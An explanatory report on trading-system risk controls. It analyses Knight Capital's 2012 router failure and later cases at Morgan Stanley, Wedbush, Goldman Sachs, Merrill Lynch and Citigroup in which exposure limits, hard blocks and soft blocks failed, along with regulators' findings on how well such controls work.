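Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that exchange officials and some Knight employees sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers within minutes. Knight's technology staff then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left the old code on those servers, so further orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg there too.

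Going back to the last working version, a normal response to a bad software release, was dangerous here because the customers' orders had also changed. The old version had been safe in July, when no order carried the flag.

The SEC didn't say when the rollback took place. According to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, trading volume on the exchange was 12 percent above its recent average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the average, and was close to normal by 10:15. That pattern fits a fault that spread partway through, but doesn't prove that this happened.

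Accounts also differ on who ended the episode. The SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending the orders. According to a press report based on unnamed sources and quoted on Slashdot, exchange officials first called at about 9:35, had to call several times, and then decided to shut the firm off.

In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of those stocks. In the other 74, it had sold short $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy later.

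The trades also moved prices against Knight, pushing up the prices of shares it would have to sell and pushing down the prices of shares it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the episode, and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

Knight Capital Group (2012) announced the next day that it had closed the whole position at a loss of about $440 million, the figure most early reports used. The company later put the trading loss at $457.6 million, or $461.1 million with related costs, which is why the SEC's figure is $460 million.

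Knight could not undo most of the trades. About 148 stocks were initially thought to be involved, but the exchange cancelled trades in only six, according to IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market*. The rules allowed cancellation only when a trade's price was far enough from a reference price, for example 10 percent away for a stock worth $25 or less. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair, refused to go beyond those rules. She saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Other firms had traded with Knight in good faith, and some would have lost money if the exchanges had reversed the trades.

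### The limits that Knight had

Knight did have pre-trade controls. The systems that received customers' orders, managed them and matched some of them inside the firm all checked for mistakes. But these checks came before the orders reached SMARS, and the 212 orders that passed through them were valid. The fault arose in SMARS, the last software before the market, and Knight had no adequate controls between it and the exchange.

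One control extended to child orders. Knight limited the price of a parent order, and so of its child orders, to within 9.5 percent of the best market price when SMARS received the parent order. This limit didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, including the 212 parent orders. Even if it had applied, it would have stopped the buying or selling of a stock only after the price had moved 9.5 percent.

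A limit on the size of each order would not have helped either, since the average trade was for about 100 shares. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Power Peg's counter used to make much the same comparison, but it was part of the router's own code, so a change to the router could disable it without anyone noticing. A separate check on outgoing orders would have needed only the customers' orders and a running total. If each of the 212 orders had been for 1,000 shares, that check would have stopped the router after 212,000 shares, or about 0.05 percent of what it traded.

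Knight also limited its positions, but it had not connected the limit on the account where the unwanted stock piled up to the software that sent orders. This was the 33 Account, which held shares from trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to unfilled customer orders. Its limit was $2 million, counting purchases and short sales together, and the orders continued after the account exceeded it.

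Knight also had no automatic limit on the exposure of the whole firm. Some trading groups had position limits, but these didn't count orders that were still waiting to trade. The firm clearly knew how to build an automatic stop, because one group had strategies that shut down when their losses or profits passed a set limit, but it hadn't applied the idea to the router.

Knight relied on a monitoring screen called PMON, which displayed positions after trades were made. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It also didn't display the limits, so a person watching had to remember that the 33 Account was supposed to stay below $2 million. When trading was heavy, PMON fell behind and its figures became inaccurate, as happened that morning.

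Senior staff still saw a large position building up in the 33 Account at the opening, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources. A limit that someone has to notice, remember and act on is only a guideline, and the account's limit also depended on a screen that worked worst in a crisis.

The checks required by other trading laws also failed. Knight labeled many short sales as sales of shares it owned and had not arranged to borrow shares for them.

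### Why nobody pulled the plug

A person could have stopped the router by hand. Dave Lauer, a former high-frequency trader, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that he would have been surprised if it had run for even a minute or two. Howard Tai of the consultancy Aite Group said that every firm where he had worked had an automatic kill switch for such cases.

Knight had no procedure to tell its technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system, and they spent time diagnosing the problem. They may also have hesitated because Knight was a market maker. A trading firm can usually stop whenever it likes, but a market maker is expected to keep offering to buy and sell unless there is a major error, according to Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012).

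Firms that stop trading can be criticized too. Allspaw (2019) compared Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which halted its own trading for several hours in July 2015 after finding a software problem. Critics had attacked Knight for continuing to trade, but a newspaper column mocked the exchange for stopping. Allspaw argued that people make these decisions without knowing the outcome.

Even so, Knight stood to lose less by stopping than by continuing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2011 was $397.4 million, or roughly $6 million per trading day. Popper (2012) calculated that the faulty router cost the firm about $10 million a minute. Closing the entire firm for a day would have cost it less in revenue than it lost in one minute of the fault, although some customers might have left for good. Disconnecting only SMARS, which handled about 1 percent of US stock trading, would have cost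 far less. Nobody at Knight knew the size of the loss at 9:35, which is a reason for firms to decide in advance when to shut a system down.

### If the limit had been connected

Some rough arithmetic gives an idea of how much difference an automatic limit would have made. Purchases and short sales together came to $6.65 billion, which built up over 45 minutes:

$$\frac{\$3.5 \text{ billion} + \$3.15 \text{ billion}}{45 \times 60 \text{ seconds}} \approx \$2.5 \text{ million a second}$$

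At that pace, the 33 Account would have reached its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds.

This assumes that the positions grew evenly, but the volume figures suggest that they grew slowly at first. Even if the router had started at a hundredth of its average pace, it would have reached the limit in about 80 seconds. The exposure would still have been $2 million, because this kind of limit depends on the amount of exposure, not on the time taken to reach it.

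The earlier overshoot formula, order rate times order value times delay, also applies here. The table assumes an even pace of orders and a loss of 7 percent of the position, which is about what Knight lost.

| Control on SMARS | When it stops the orders | Position by then | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million limit, current data | After 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
| $500 million limit, current data | After 3 minutes 23 seconds | $500 million | $35 million |
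| $2 million limit, data five minutes old | After 5 minutes 1 second | $741 million | $52 million |
| No connected limit, as happened | After 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The losses in the first three rows are probably too high, since a smaller position would have moved prices less. But the third row shows the risk of simply connecting PMON to the router. A strict limit with late data could have allowed larger losses than a loose one with current data. The five-minute delay is invented, but PMON did run late that morning.

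The $500 million row is closer to the legal requirement, which was a limit for the whole firm rather than a single holding account. Knight's parent company had $1.4 billion of shareholders' equity in September 2011, so a firm-wide limit of several hundred million dollars would have been plausible. Knight would still have lost money under that limit, but not enough to threaten its survival.

That limit would have worked only if it counted purchases and short sales separately. Knight's long and short positions differed by only $350 million, so they would not have reached a $500 million limit on net exposure.

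Several kinds of trade passed through the 33 Account, so connecting its $2 million limit to a hard block could have stopped legitimate business whenever an unrelated problem filled the account. The SEC gave no reason why the limit wasn't connected, but fear of false alarms may have been part of it. Knight could have reduced that risk by raising the limit to $20 million, which, at the average pace, would still have stopped the router in about eight seconds.

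### Why the reviews missed the gap

Knight's compliance department, working with business and technology staff, began assessing the firm's controls before the rule took effect in July 2011. They concluded that Knight complied with it. According to the SEC, they mostly listed the controls the firm already had and confirmed that each one worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or whether PMON could stop an order.

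A review can list a firm's controls accurately and still miss the ones that are absent. PMON presumably passed such a review, because it displayed positions as intended. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Pfeifer, 2013) quotes a better method from Daniel Hawke of the SEC's enforcement division, who spoke when the agency announced the case. He said brokers should ask of each component, "What would happen if the component malfunctions", and what would limit the harm. Asking this about SMARS shows that there was no control between the router and the market.

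Knight's written description of its controls, which the rule requires, was also incomplete. In September 2011 it left out one of the firm's main trading groups. A January 2012 draft still left out the desk that acted as lead market maker in certain securities, and Knight added that desk only in July 2012, a year after the rule took effect. Staff also disagreed about whether some of the review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or just to confirm that they existed.

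The missing desk had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011. Knight had run a disaster recovery test over a weekend using made-up data, and on Monday morning the desk was still using that data to generate its offers. Knight then restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a line about test data to a checklist.

These repairs were sensible and would probably have prevented a second accident of the same kind. But Knight didn't ask why a program with bad data could keep sending orders until it had lost millions of dollars. A fix for that problem might also have covered SMARS, since a check on exposure works the same way whether the cause is stale data or an old function. The SEC concluded that Knight had responded too narrowly.

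In March 2012, Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, signed the yearly certificate that the rule requires. It stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the firm's controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error Joyce hadn't noticed, and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had already signed similar statements for him, with a similar error.

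The wording probably made no difference to what happened in August. The nine signatures are more troubling, because all nine signers believed Knight complied but were relying on reviews that had never examined how the router could fail, and each signature made the next one seem safer.

### Did the rule fail, or did Knight fail to follow it?

The disaster came a little over a year after most of the rule took effect, which raises doubts about whether the rule works. The requirement that mattered most, automatic limits on total exposure, was newer. In June 2011 the SEC gave brokers until 30 November to install these limits, after industry groups warned that many firms didn't have them. Knight had therefore been breaking that part of the rule for eight months.

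One reading is that the rule was sound and Knight never complied with it. In a comment on Allspaw's Kitchen Soap post, a reader who signed as JC argued that the SEC had demanded exactly the right control well in advance, a limit at the gateway to the market, and that Knight had connected a router without one. In a statement the week of the failure, quoted by CMS in *SEC* (2012), Schapiro similarly noted that existing rules already required brokers to check their trading computers.

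Allspaw disagreed with this way of judging the firm. The rule asks for "appropriate" limits and "reasonably designed" controls, and in his view a regulator can decide what those words mean by looking at the outcome, so that any accident makes the controls unreasonable. On 31 July, Knight's engineers thought their design was reasonable, or they would have changed it.

This objection has some force against parts of the SEC's case. The agency faulted Knight for not having a second technician check the installation and for having no plan to test unused code, but the rule doesn't mention either requirement. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule and that some of the charges resembled separate proposed rules on technology, which wouldn't have applied to most brokers.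 A firm reading the Market Access Rule in 2011 could hardly have known it had to have two people check every software release.

The hindsight objection fails against the charge about exposure, because Knight had no firm-wide limit that could reject orders. An inspector could have found this on 31 July, before the accident, by asking what would happen when the 33 Account passed $2 million, since a screen can't block an order.

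Allspaw's argument also supports the rule in one respect. He cited Nancy Leveson, a software safety expert, who told the SEC's 2012 roundtable that reviewers still found worrying gaps in the Space Shuttle's software, although NASA was spending $100 million a year to maintain it. If even that much care can't produce perfect code, a second technician wouldn't have made Knight safe. The firm needed a limit outside the router that would apply whatever the router did.

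The evidence suggests that Knight didn't comply with the rule, at least on the control that would have saved it. We can therefore learn little from its failure about how well a connected limit works, because Knight didn't have one. But the failure does count against the way the rule checks compliance. The SEC let firms assess themselves and had the chief executive sign the result. At Knight, this led to a year of meetings, drafts and certificates in which nobody found a gap that a simple test would have exposed.

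### The rescue and the penalty

Knight needed to quickly sell the stock it had accumulated, and Goldman Sachs agreed to buy it at a discount. On 2 August Knight said that its capital had been "severely impacted" but that its brokerage subsidiaries still met the legal minimum. The SEC later found that the losses had caused significant problems meeting that minimum. Some large customers stopped sending orders, and by the end of the week Knight's shares had lost more than 60 percent of their value.

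The following Monday, 6 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced $400 million of new money from Jefferies, Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel and TD Ameritrade. In exchange, the firms received preferred shares that they could convert into about 73 percent of the company, which would leave existing shareholders with about 27 percent. A deal of that size normally needs a shareholder vote, but Knight used an exception for companies in danger of failing. Knight Capital Group (2012) said that waiting for a vote would have seriously jeopardized its survival, because it depended on short-term funding that lenders could withdraw from one day to the next.

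Knight remained independent only until July 2013, when it merged with Getco, one of its rescuers, to form KCG Holdings.

The SEC announced its settlement with Knight that October, in its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. It censured Knight and imposed a $12 million penalty, about as much as the router had lost every 70 seconds. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, order routers, firm-wide limits and plans for handling incidents. Knight could propose alternatives to the consultant's recommendations but had to accept the consultant's final decision, and it couldn't dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's approval.

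## How have limits failed since Knight?

Knight had no firm-wide limit that could reject an order. The firms in the main later cases did have automatic limits, and some of those limits stopped bad orders as planned. When limits failed, it was usually because people had set them too high or could raise, remove or click past them without much thought.

Most of the public facts come from settlements with regulators. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, while Wedbush admitted wrongdoing. Citigroup settled with two British regulators, whose notices describe its May 2022 error almost minute by minute.

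### Limits raised on request

On 25 October 2012, less than three months after Knight's failure, David Miller, an employee of the broker Rochdale Securities, bought 1,625,000 Apple shares for almost $1 billion. A customer had supposedly ordered 1,625. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2014), Miller hoped to share the profit with the customer if Apple rose after announcing its earnings that day. When the price fell, he claimed to have made a mistake.

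About 860,200 of the shares, worth $525 million, went through Morgan Stanley's electronic trading desk, which limited Rochdale's net purchases to $200 million a day. The limit was a hard block, so buying could continue past $200 million only if Morgan Stanley raised it. Its staff raised it to $500 million at 12:39 p.m. and to $750 million at 3:23 p.m.

Morgan Stanley twice raised Rochdale's limit under a procedure that looked careful on paper, but the recorded reason was in effect only that Rochdale was trading more. The employee who dealt with the customer asked a supervisor to enter the increase, and another supervisor had to confirm it. Staff selected the reason from a drop-down menu, and both times they chose "trading style", a general term for how a customer was trading on a particular day.

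Morgan Stanley's written procedures gave no criteria for increasing credit limits. One supervisor who confirmed the increases thought that the limits existed mainly to catch typing errors. The employee in contact with Miller had asked whether the orders were a mistake, a question that could help catch a typing error but not fraud. Miller had not requested a higher limit and didn't know that Rochdale was close to the old one. Morgan Stanley told nobody at Rochdale about the increases, and it gave the SEC no record of ever refusing one in such a situation.

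The desk also had soft blocks on single orders, and Miller's trades set them off 20 times. In 19 cases the order was larger than $10 million, and in the other the price was wrong. Staff released all 20 orders within seconds, one after nine seconds. Nobody considered these blocks when deciding on the second increase.

Rochdale sold the shares by the following day and lost about $5.3 million. The loss left it with too little capital to keep trading, and it closed in early 2013. A court sentenced Miller to 30 months in prison, and Morgan Stanley paid a $4 million penalty.

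Keeping the limit at $200 million would have reduced Rochdale's loss only to roughly $3.6 million, assuming the same loss per share. At the average price of about $610, Rochdale could still have bought 328,000 shares through Morgan Stanley. Miller bought another 765,000 or so elsewhere, so the total would have been about 1.1 million shares.

The original limit was probably too high as well. Morgan Stanley had given Rochdale a standard starting limit in 2009. A 2.7 percent fall in a $200 million holding would have cost Rochdale $5.3 million, as much as the loss that put it out of business. A limit based on Rochdale's capital would presumably have been much lower. To prevent the limit increases, Morgan Stanley could have called somebody at Rochdale other than Miller. That person could have compared the trades with the customer's order for 1,625 shares.

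### Limits left in customers' hands

At Morgan Stanley, the broker's own staff at least decided on each increase. Wedbush, which had sold unfiltered access before the Market Access Rule banned the practice, let customers send orders to exchanges through trading platforms it didn't own. In June 2014 the SEC accused Wedbush and two of its officials of violating the rule, in part because the firm lacked direct and exclusive control over the settings in those platforms (SEC, 2014). Wedbush consistently ranked among the five largest firms by trading volume on Nasdaq.

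Feldman recounts in *In the Matter of Wedbush Securities Inc*, a summary of the case for law students, that before the rule took effect, Wedbush had obtained statements from the platforms' providers about who controlled the risk settings. Wedbush had good reason to look further. Two of its customers had given access to a trader who broke into other people's accounts and manipulated the market. The SEC had also told Wedbush that its checks on short sales were deficient and raised concerns about its largest customer.

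That November, Wedbush admitted wrongdoing, paid $2.44 million and agreed to hire an independent consultant. The SEC (2014) found that some firms using Wedbush's market access had thousands of "essentially anonymous" overseas traders.

The case doesn't depend on a single large loss, but an example shows how a loss could arise. Suppose a customer reaches a $10 million limit at noon, holding shares that have fallen in price. The customer may want to buy more in the hope of a recovery. The broker bears any loss the customer can't pay, so it needs the limit most when the customer most wants to raise it. If the customer can change the limit, it protects the broker only from mistakes the customer also wants to avoid.

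Wedbush could have checked the providers' statements by logging in as a customer and trying to raise a limit. It would then have had to lock any setting that a customer could change and find out who was trading under its name.

### Blocks lifted during the fault

Goldman Sachs had blocks that customers couldn't change, and they worked until the bank's own staff switched them off. On 20 August 2013, Goldman had new software for matching clients' options orders with its own offers to trade. It meant the offers to stay inside the system until a client's order arrived, but a configuration error turned them into live orders priced at $1 each. About 16,000 reached the options exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began, according to the SEC (2015).

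Goldman had circuit breakers that cut off outgoing order messages when their rate exceeded a set limit. An employee in the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems lifted several of these blocks by hand. He believed he had the authority, and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a lawyer's summary of the case, adds that staff lifted the blocks repeatedly and continued for two minutes after the market opened.

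By then Goldman had stopped creating the orders and begun to cancel those already sent, but another part of the firm was lifting the breakers. If the breakers also held back cancellations, staff might have thought that lifting them would help. Following FIA's advice that a message limit should never reject a cancellation would remove that reason for lifting them.

Within minutes of the opening, Goldman had traded about 1.5 million options contracts, representing 150 million shares. It could have lost $500 million but lost about $38 million, mostly because the exchanges cancelled trades or adjusted their prices. Goldman's mistake was a luckier kind than Knight's, since $1 was obviously the wrong price for many of the options.

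Two changes would each have prevented much of the damage. The first would have been to apply the regular-hours price checks before the opening, when Goldman used much wider ones. The SEC found that the regular checks would have caught thousands of the orders. The second would have been to keep the circuit breakers on until someone found out why they had tripped, because a block that staff can remove without giving a reason works like a soft block. Goldman had a policy on lifting the breakers, but not all the employees concerned had received or fully understood it.

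The SEC also criticized Goldman's firm-wide exposure limit, which played no part in the incident. Goldman calculated its exposure only every 30 minutes, left out several business units for months, and could not automatically stop orders when the firm went over the limit. At the average pace of Knight's router, about $2.5 million a second, a fault could have added $4.5 billion of exposure between two calculations.

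### Limits too high to matter

Merrill Lynch set its limits so high that they hardly ever stopped an order. To comply with the Market Access Rule, Merrill used four hard blocks: a maximum number of shares, a maximum value, a price check and a test for duplicate orders. In July 2011, the limit for most orders from its institutional stock business ranged from 5 million to 25 million shares, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day but had a limit of 5 million shares per order. If a trader had mistakenly added two zeros to an order for 50,000 shares, the share limit would have allowed the resulting order for 5 million, equal to about 63 days of normal trading.

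The SEC found that Merrill disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In several cases, the number of shares was correct but the order went out too fast. In September 2012, a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market at once, although the customer wanted it spread over the day. The price rose 4 percent in less than two seconds. In April 2013, Merrill used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell more than 99 percent in less than two seconds.

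*Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq, 2016) gives the most detailed example. On 17 May 2013, with less than a minute of trading left, a Merrill trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum at whatever price the market offered. The trader then worried that part of the order was stuck and told an algorithm to sell another 150,000 shares aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent, with nearly all of the drop in the last second. The exchanges later cancelled every trade at or below $87.56.

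The first Anadarko order was worth about $36 million and equaled 12 percent of an average day's volume. Spread over a few hours, it might have been an ordinary trade. A size limit strict enough to block it would also block many legitimate orders, unless the limit applied only to orders sent to the market all at once. After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut some of its limits from 25 million shares to 50,000.

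A price collar would have suited these errors better. If Merrill had limited each unpriced order to prices within 5 percent of the market price at the start, the selling in Anadarko would have stopped at about $85.73. When the rule took effect in July 2011, some of the firm's desks had no control that compared an order's price with the quoted price.

Merrill reviewed its controls and concluded that they were working as expected. Like Knight's reviewers, its staff didn't ask whether the settings made sense. They had plenty of evidence that something was wrong, because Merrill had asked the exchanges to cancel trades as clearly erroneous more than 200 times between July 2011 and October 2014, or more than once a week on average. If the firm had run the orders behind those trades through its limits and counted how many passed, it would have had a good idea of which limits to lower.

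### Citigroup and the $444 billion basket

Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022 is an especially useful example because the same order hit both hard and soft blocks. It was a public holiday in Britain, and Citigroup's London brokerage had received a large client order for futures on the MSCI World share index. A trader wanted to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling a $58 million basket of European shares. A tool for assembling the basket was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the desk's order system.

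The system let traders enter either the value of a basket in dollars or the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). (The Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, regulates financial markets in Britain.)

The trader checked the size, but in a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed wasn't working that morning, so the system replaced the missing index price with −1, multiplied it by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

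At 8:56 a.m. a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode the soft warnings; the only other option was to cancel everything. The hard blocks removed the largest orders. A final window then showed the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm it.

The remaining orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, which began selling the shares in small pieces. The FCA's figures trace what happened to the basket:

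| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The basket as typed | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Stopped by soft blocks | 0 | $0 |
| Rejected on arrival at CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by CitiSmart after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in under 14 minutes, 24 times what the trader had intended to sell, and lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain stood just over 4 percent below its previous close. The press called the episode the Nordic flash crash, although the orders reached exchanges in 13 countries, only four of them Nordic. The FCA wrote only that the sales "coincided" with the fall, but the timing and size of the sales strongly suggest that they caused it.

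### The hard and soft blocks compared

The hard blocks in the order system stopped 56 percent of the basket by value. The soft blocks stopped none of it, though their limits were tight enough to do so. One applied to any basket above $100 million, so it covered the mistaken order but not the intended $58 million one. Others applied to any single stock order above $50 million or above 30 percent of the stock's average daily volume.

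The design of the warning window explains some of the failure. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises Britain's banks and largest investment firms, reports that the window mixed 65 hard-block warnings with hundreds of soft ones. The most important warning, about the basket's total value, was at the bottom of the list, and it showed only that the system couldn't find the total because market data was missing. So one broken data source had disabled both the trader's own check and the basket warning. The system could have added up the individual orders instead, as it did moments later for the final confirmation.

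Better warnings, without more hard blocks, might not have prevented Citigroup's error. The final confirmation was much closer to a good warning, since it displayed a single total, but the trader approved it even though that total was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. People who have just dismissed 711 warnings probably won't read another carefully. Traders on the desk also saw such windows often. After a smaller error there in November 2020, a trader said that one of these warnings appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

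Citigroup's case involves one trader on one morning, so it is weak evidence of how often soft blocks fail. Published cases also make soft blocks look worse than they are, because regulators don't write notices about the orders that traders correct after a soft block. The case is stronger evidence that a firm can't rely on a soft block to stop a catastrophic order.

The hard blocks limited each stock in a basket to $2 billion and 200 million shares, but they did not limit the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have cancelled every order. A hard block on orders larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume would have done the same, but Citigroup applied it only to orders going straight to exchanges, not to orders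 going through its algorithms.

Lowering the limit on each stock would not have been enough. Citigroup later cut it from $2 billion to $250 million. If that limit had been in place on 2 May, the 291 orders that got through could still have totaled as much as:

$$291 \times \$250 \text{ million} \approx \$73 \text{ billion}$$

Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London and extended the daily volume block to orders going through its algorithms. The $4 billion limit is 69 times the size of the basket that the trader meant to sell. If the trader's only mistake had been an extra zero, the resulting $580 million order would have passed that limit and triggered only the soft block at $100 million. The desk needed both kinds of block because a much lower hard limit might have stopped genuine business, since the client trade that morning had created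 more than $1 billion of exposure.

### Who noticed, and when

None of the staff whose job was to watch for such errors stopped the selling. The team that normally monitored the desk's algorithmic orders was on planned leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the order went through, it had handed over to a team that usually looked after outside clients' orders. Within six seconds, the covering team's screen received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million each, and the PRA noted that the system showed they all came from one desk and one trader. The team didn't pass the alerts on. It telephoned other desks and read news services to find out why the market was falling.

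A separate control team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed about the other eight at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error by chance after opening a different system at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. It should have shown a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion, but the exposure was negative $800 million and growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10:30.

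The algorithm's slow pace gave the trader time to do this. It spread each order over the rest of the day in line with normal trading volume, so it never offered the whole $189 billion at once. Several automatic controls also helped by pausing a stock order when something looked wrong, for example when CitiSmart was sending messages too fast.

One of these controls paused selling in a stock once its price had moved 15 percent, and suspended only eight orders. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. The FCA thought a 5 percent threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales. The difference might have been small, since the index fell only about 4 percent and many stocks may never have moved as much as 5 percent. Citigroup restored the 5 percent threshold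 four days after the error.

### The warnings that Citigroup had

The PRA's notice covers four years of problems with Citigroup's controls. In August 2020 the firm's internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks in several trading systems, including the one that would later accept the $444 billion basket. They warned that mistaken orders could reach and disrupt the market. That audit covered other desks, but an audit of the trader's own desk in November 2020 rated only 61 percent of the controls it tested as effective.

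Staff at Citigroup also changed limits without permission. Between January 2020 and February 2021, its equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a limit on the size of their electronic quotes to clients, and 31 of those changes raised the limit. A risk committee was supposed to approve each change, but the traders didn't know that. Morgan Stanley also had an approval procedure, but the bank approved everything.

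An earlier incident, in May 2018, showed that a hard block can create a loss. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares of one company from another bank to Citigroup. Citigroup had to enter matching buy and sell orders in the closing auction, so that the two would have no net effect. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit.

Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it into two smaller orders, and one of these, to buy 2 million shares at any price, reached the auction in time. With no sale to balance it, the purchase drove up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked correctly, but it applied separately to each half of the transaction. Citigroup later programmed its system to check each exchange's limits before sending an order. It also found that it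 needed software to match such trades inside the firm.

According to the PRA, Citigroup told it regularly about the repairs and, by the end of the period under investigation, had fixed most of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had found. But the repairs had not included a hard limit on baskets in London, though New York had used one for nine years. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

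### Controls that a software change switched off

Another of Citigroup's failures came from a software bug, not from the level at which a limit was set. In January 2021 a business team asked for some checks to be removed from the firm's order router because CitiSmart already performed them earlier in the process. Because of the bug, the change also disabled the router's test for duplicate child orders, along with checks on volume and price.

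The first problem came about four months later, in May 2021, when a client's order went into a loop and the router sent about 600 child orders a second to an exchange. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's technology staff got approval from a trading desk and cancelled the parent order by 2:45, after the router had produced 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second, that would take about half an hour, so the loop had probably been running for more than ten minutes before the exchange noticed.

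Citigroup's monitoring staff noticed nothing because they relied on alerts from the control that the bug had disabled. A firm that takes a lack of alerts as a sign that its orders are fine can't tell when the control is off. As with Knight's Power Peg, the fault went unnoticed until an unusual order arrived.

Citigroup could have caught the bug in January with a simple test, by sending the router a batch of identical orders in a test environment after the change and checking that it rejected them. An independent reviewer whom the PRA required Citigroup to appoint in 2022 found that the firm tested its systems one at a time and didn't follow an order through all of them. Testing each system separately is likely to miss a fault that appears only when one system depends on another to do a check.

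### Types of failure

Several firms belong in more than one row of the table below. For example, Goldman's price checks were too wide before the opening, and Citigroup's limit on each stock was too high. The table lists each case under the failure that did the most to let the orders through, except Wedbush, which is listed under the failure at the center of the SEC's charges.

| How the limit failed | Case | What ended the episode | What would probably have been enough |
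|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had connected it to the orders | Knight, 2012 | Disconnecting the router | An exposure limit that rejects orders |
| Staff raised it on request | Morgan Stanley, 2012 | Rochdale sold the shares | A limit based on Rochdale's capital, and a call to someone other than the trader |
| The broker lacked exclusive control of it | Wedbush, 2014 | The SEC's case | Settings that only the broker could change, with tests to prove it |
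| Staff lifted it during the fault | Goldman Sachs, 2013 | Goldman cancelled orders, and exchanges cancelled or repriced trades | Regular price checks before the opening, or a block that stayed on until someone explained it |
| It was too high to matter | Merrill Lynch, 2012–2014 | The orders ran out, and exchanges cancelled some trades | A price collar fixed when the order began |
| A software change switched it off | Citigroup, 2021 | The exchange noticed, and staff cancelled the parent order | A test of every control after each change |
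| The trader dismissed it | Citigroup, 2022 | The trader noticed the wrong exposure and cancelled | A hard limit on the whole basket |

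## Do the rules work across the industry?

Regulators wrote about Knight, Citigroup and the others because something had gone badly wrong, so those cases can't show how often limits work. Other firms may have stopped similar errors without anyone outside hearing about it. Reviews of many firms and market-wide data give a better idea, but there isn't much of either.

### What supervisors found

In August 2025 the British regulator, the FCA, published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which covered ten large, medium and small principal trading firms. These firms trade with their own money. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment under RTS 6, its validation report and the supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to examine particular areas in more detail.

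All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit couldn't get past the firm's gateway. Knight had lacked such a barrier between its router and the market.

The FCA found more to criticize in how firms managed their controls. Some firms had not written down who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff poorly understood how they worked. A few self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6, such as the rules on outsourced IT. Some firms tested their algorithms against too few market scenarios, and those that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations.

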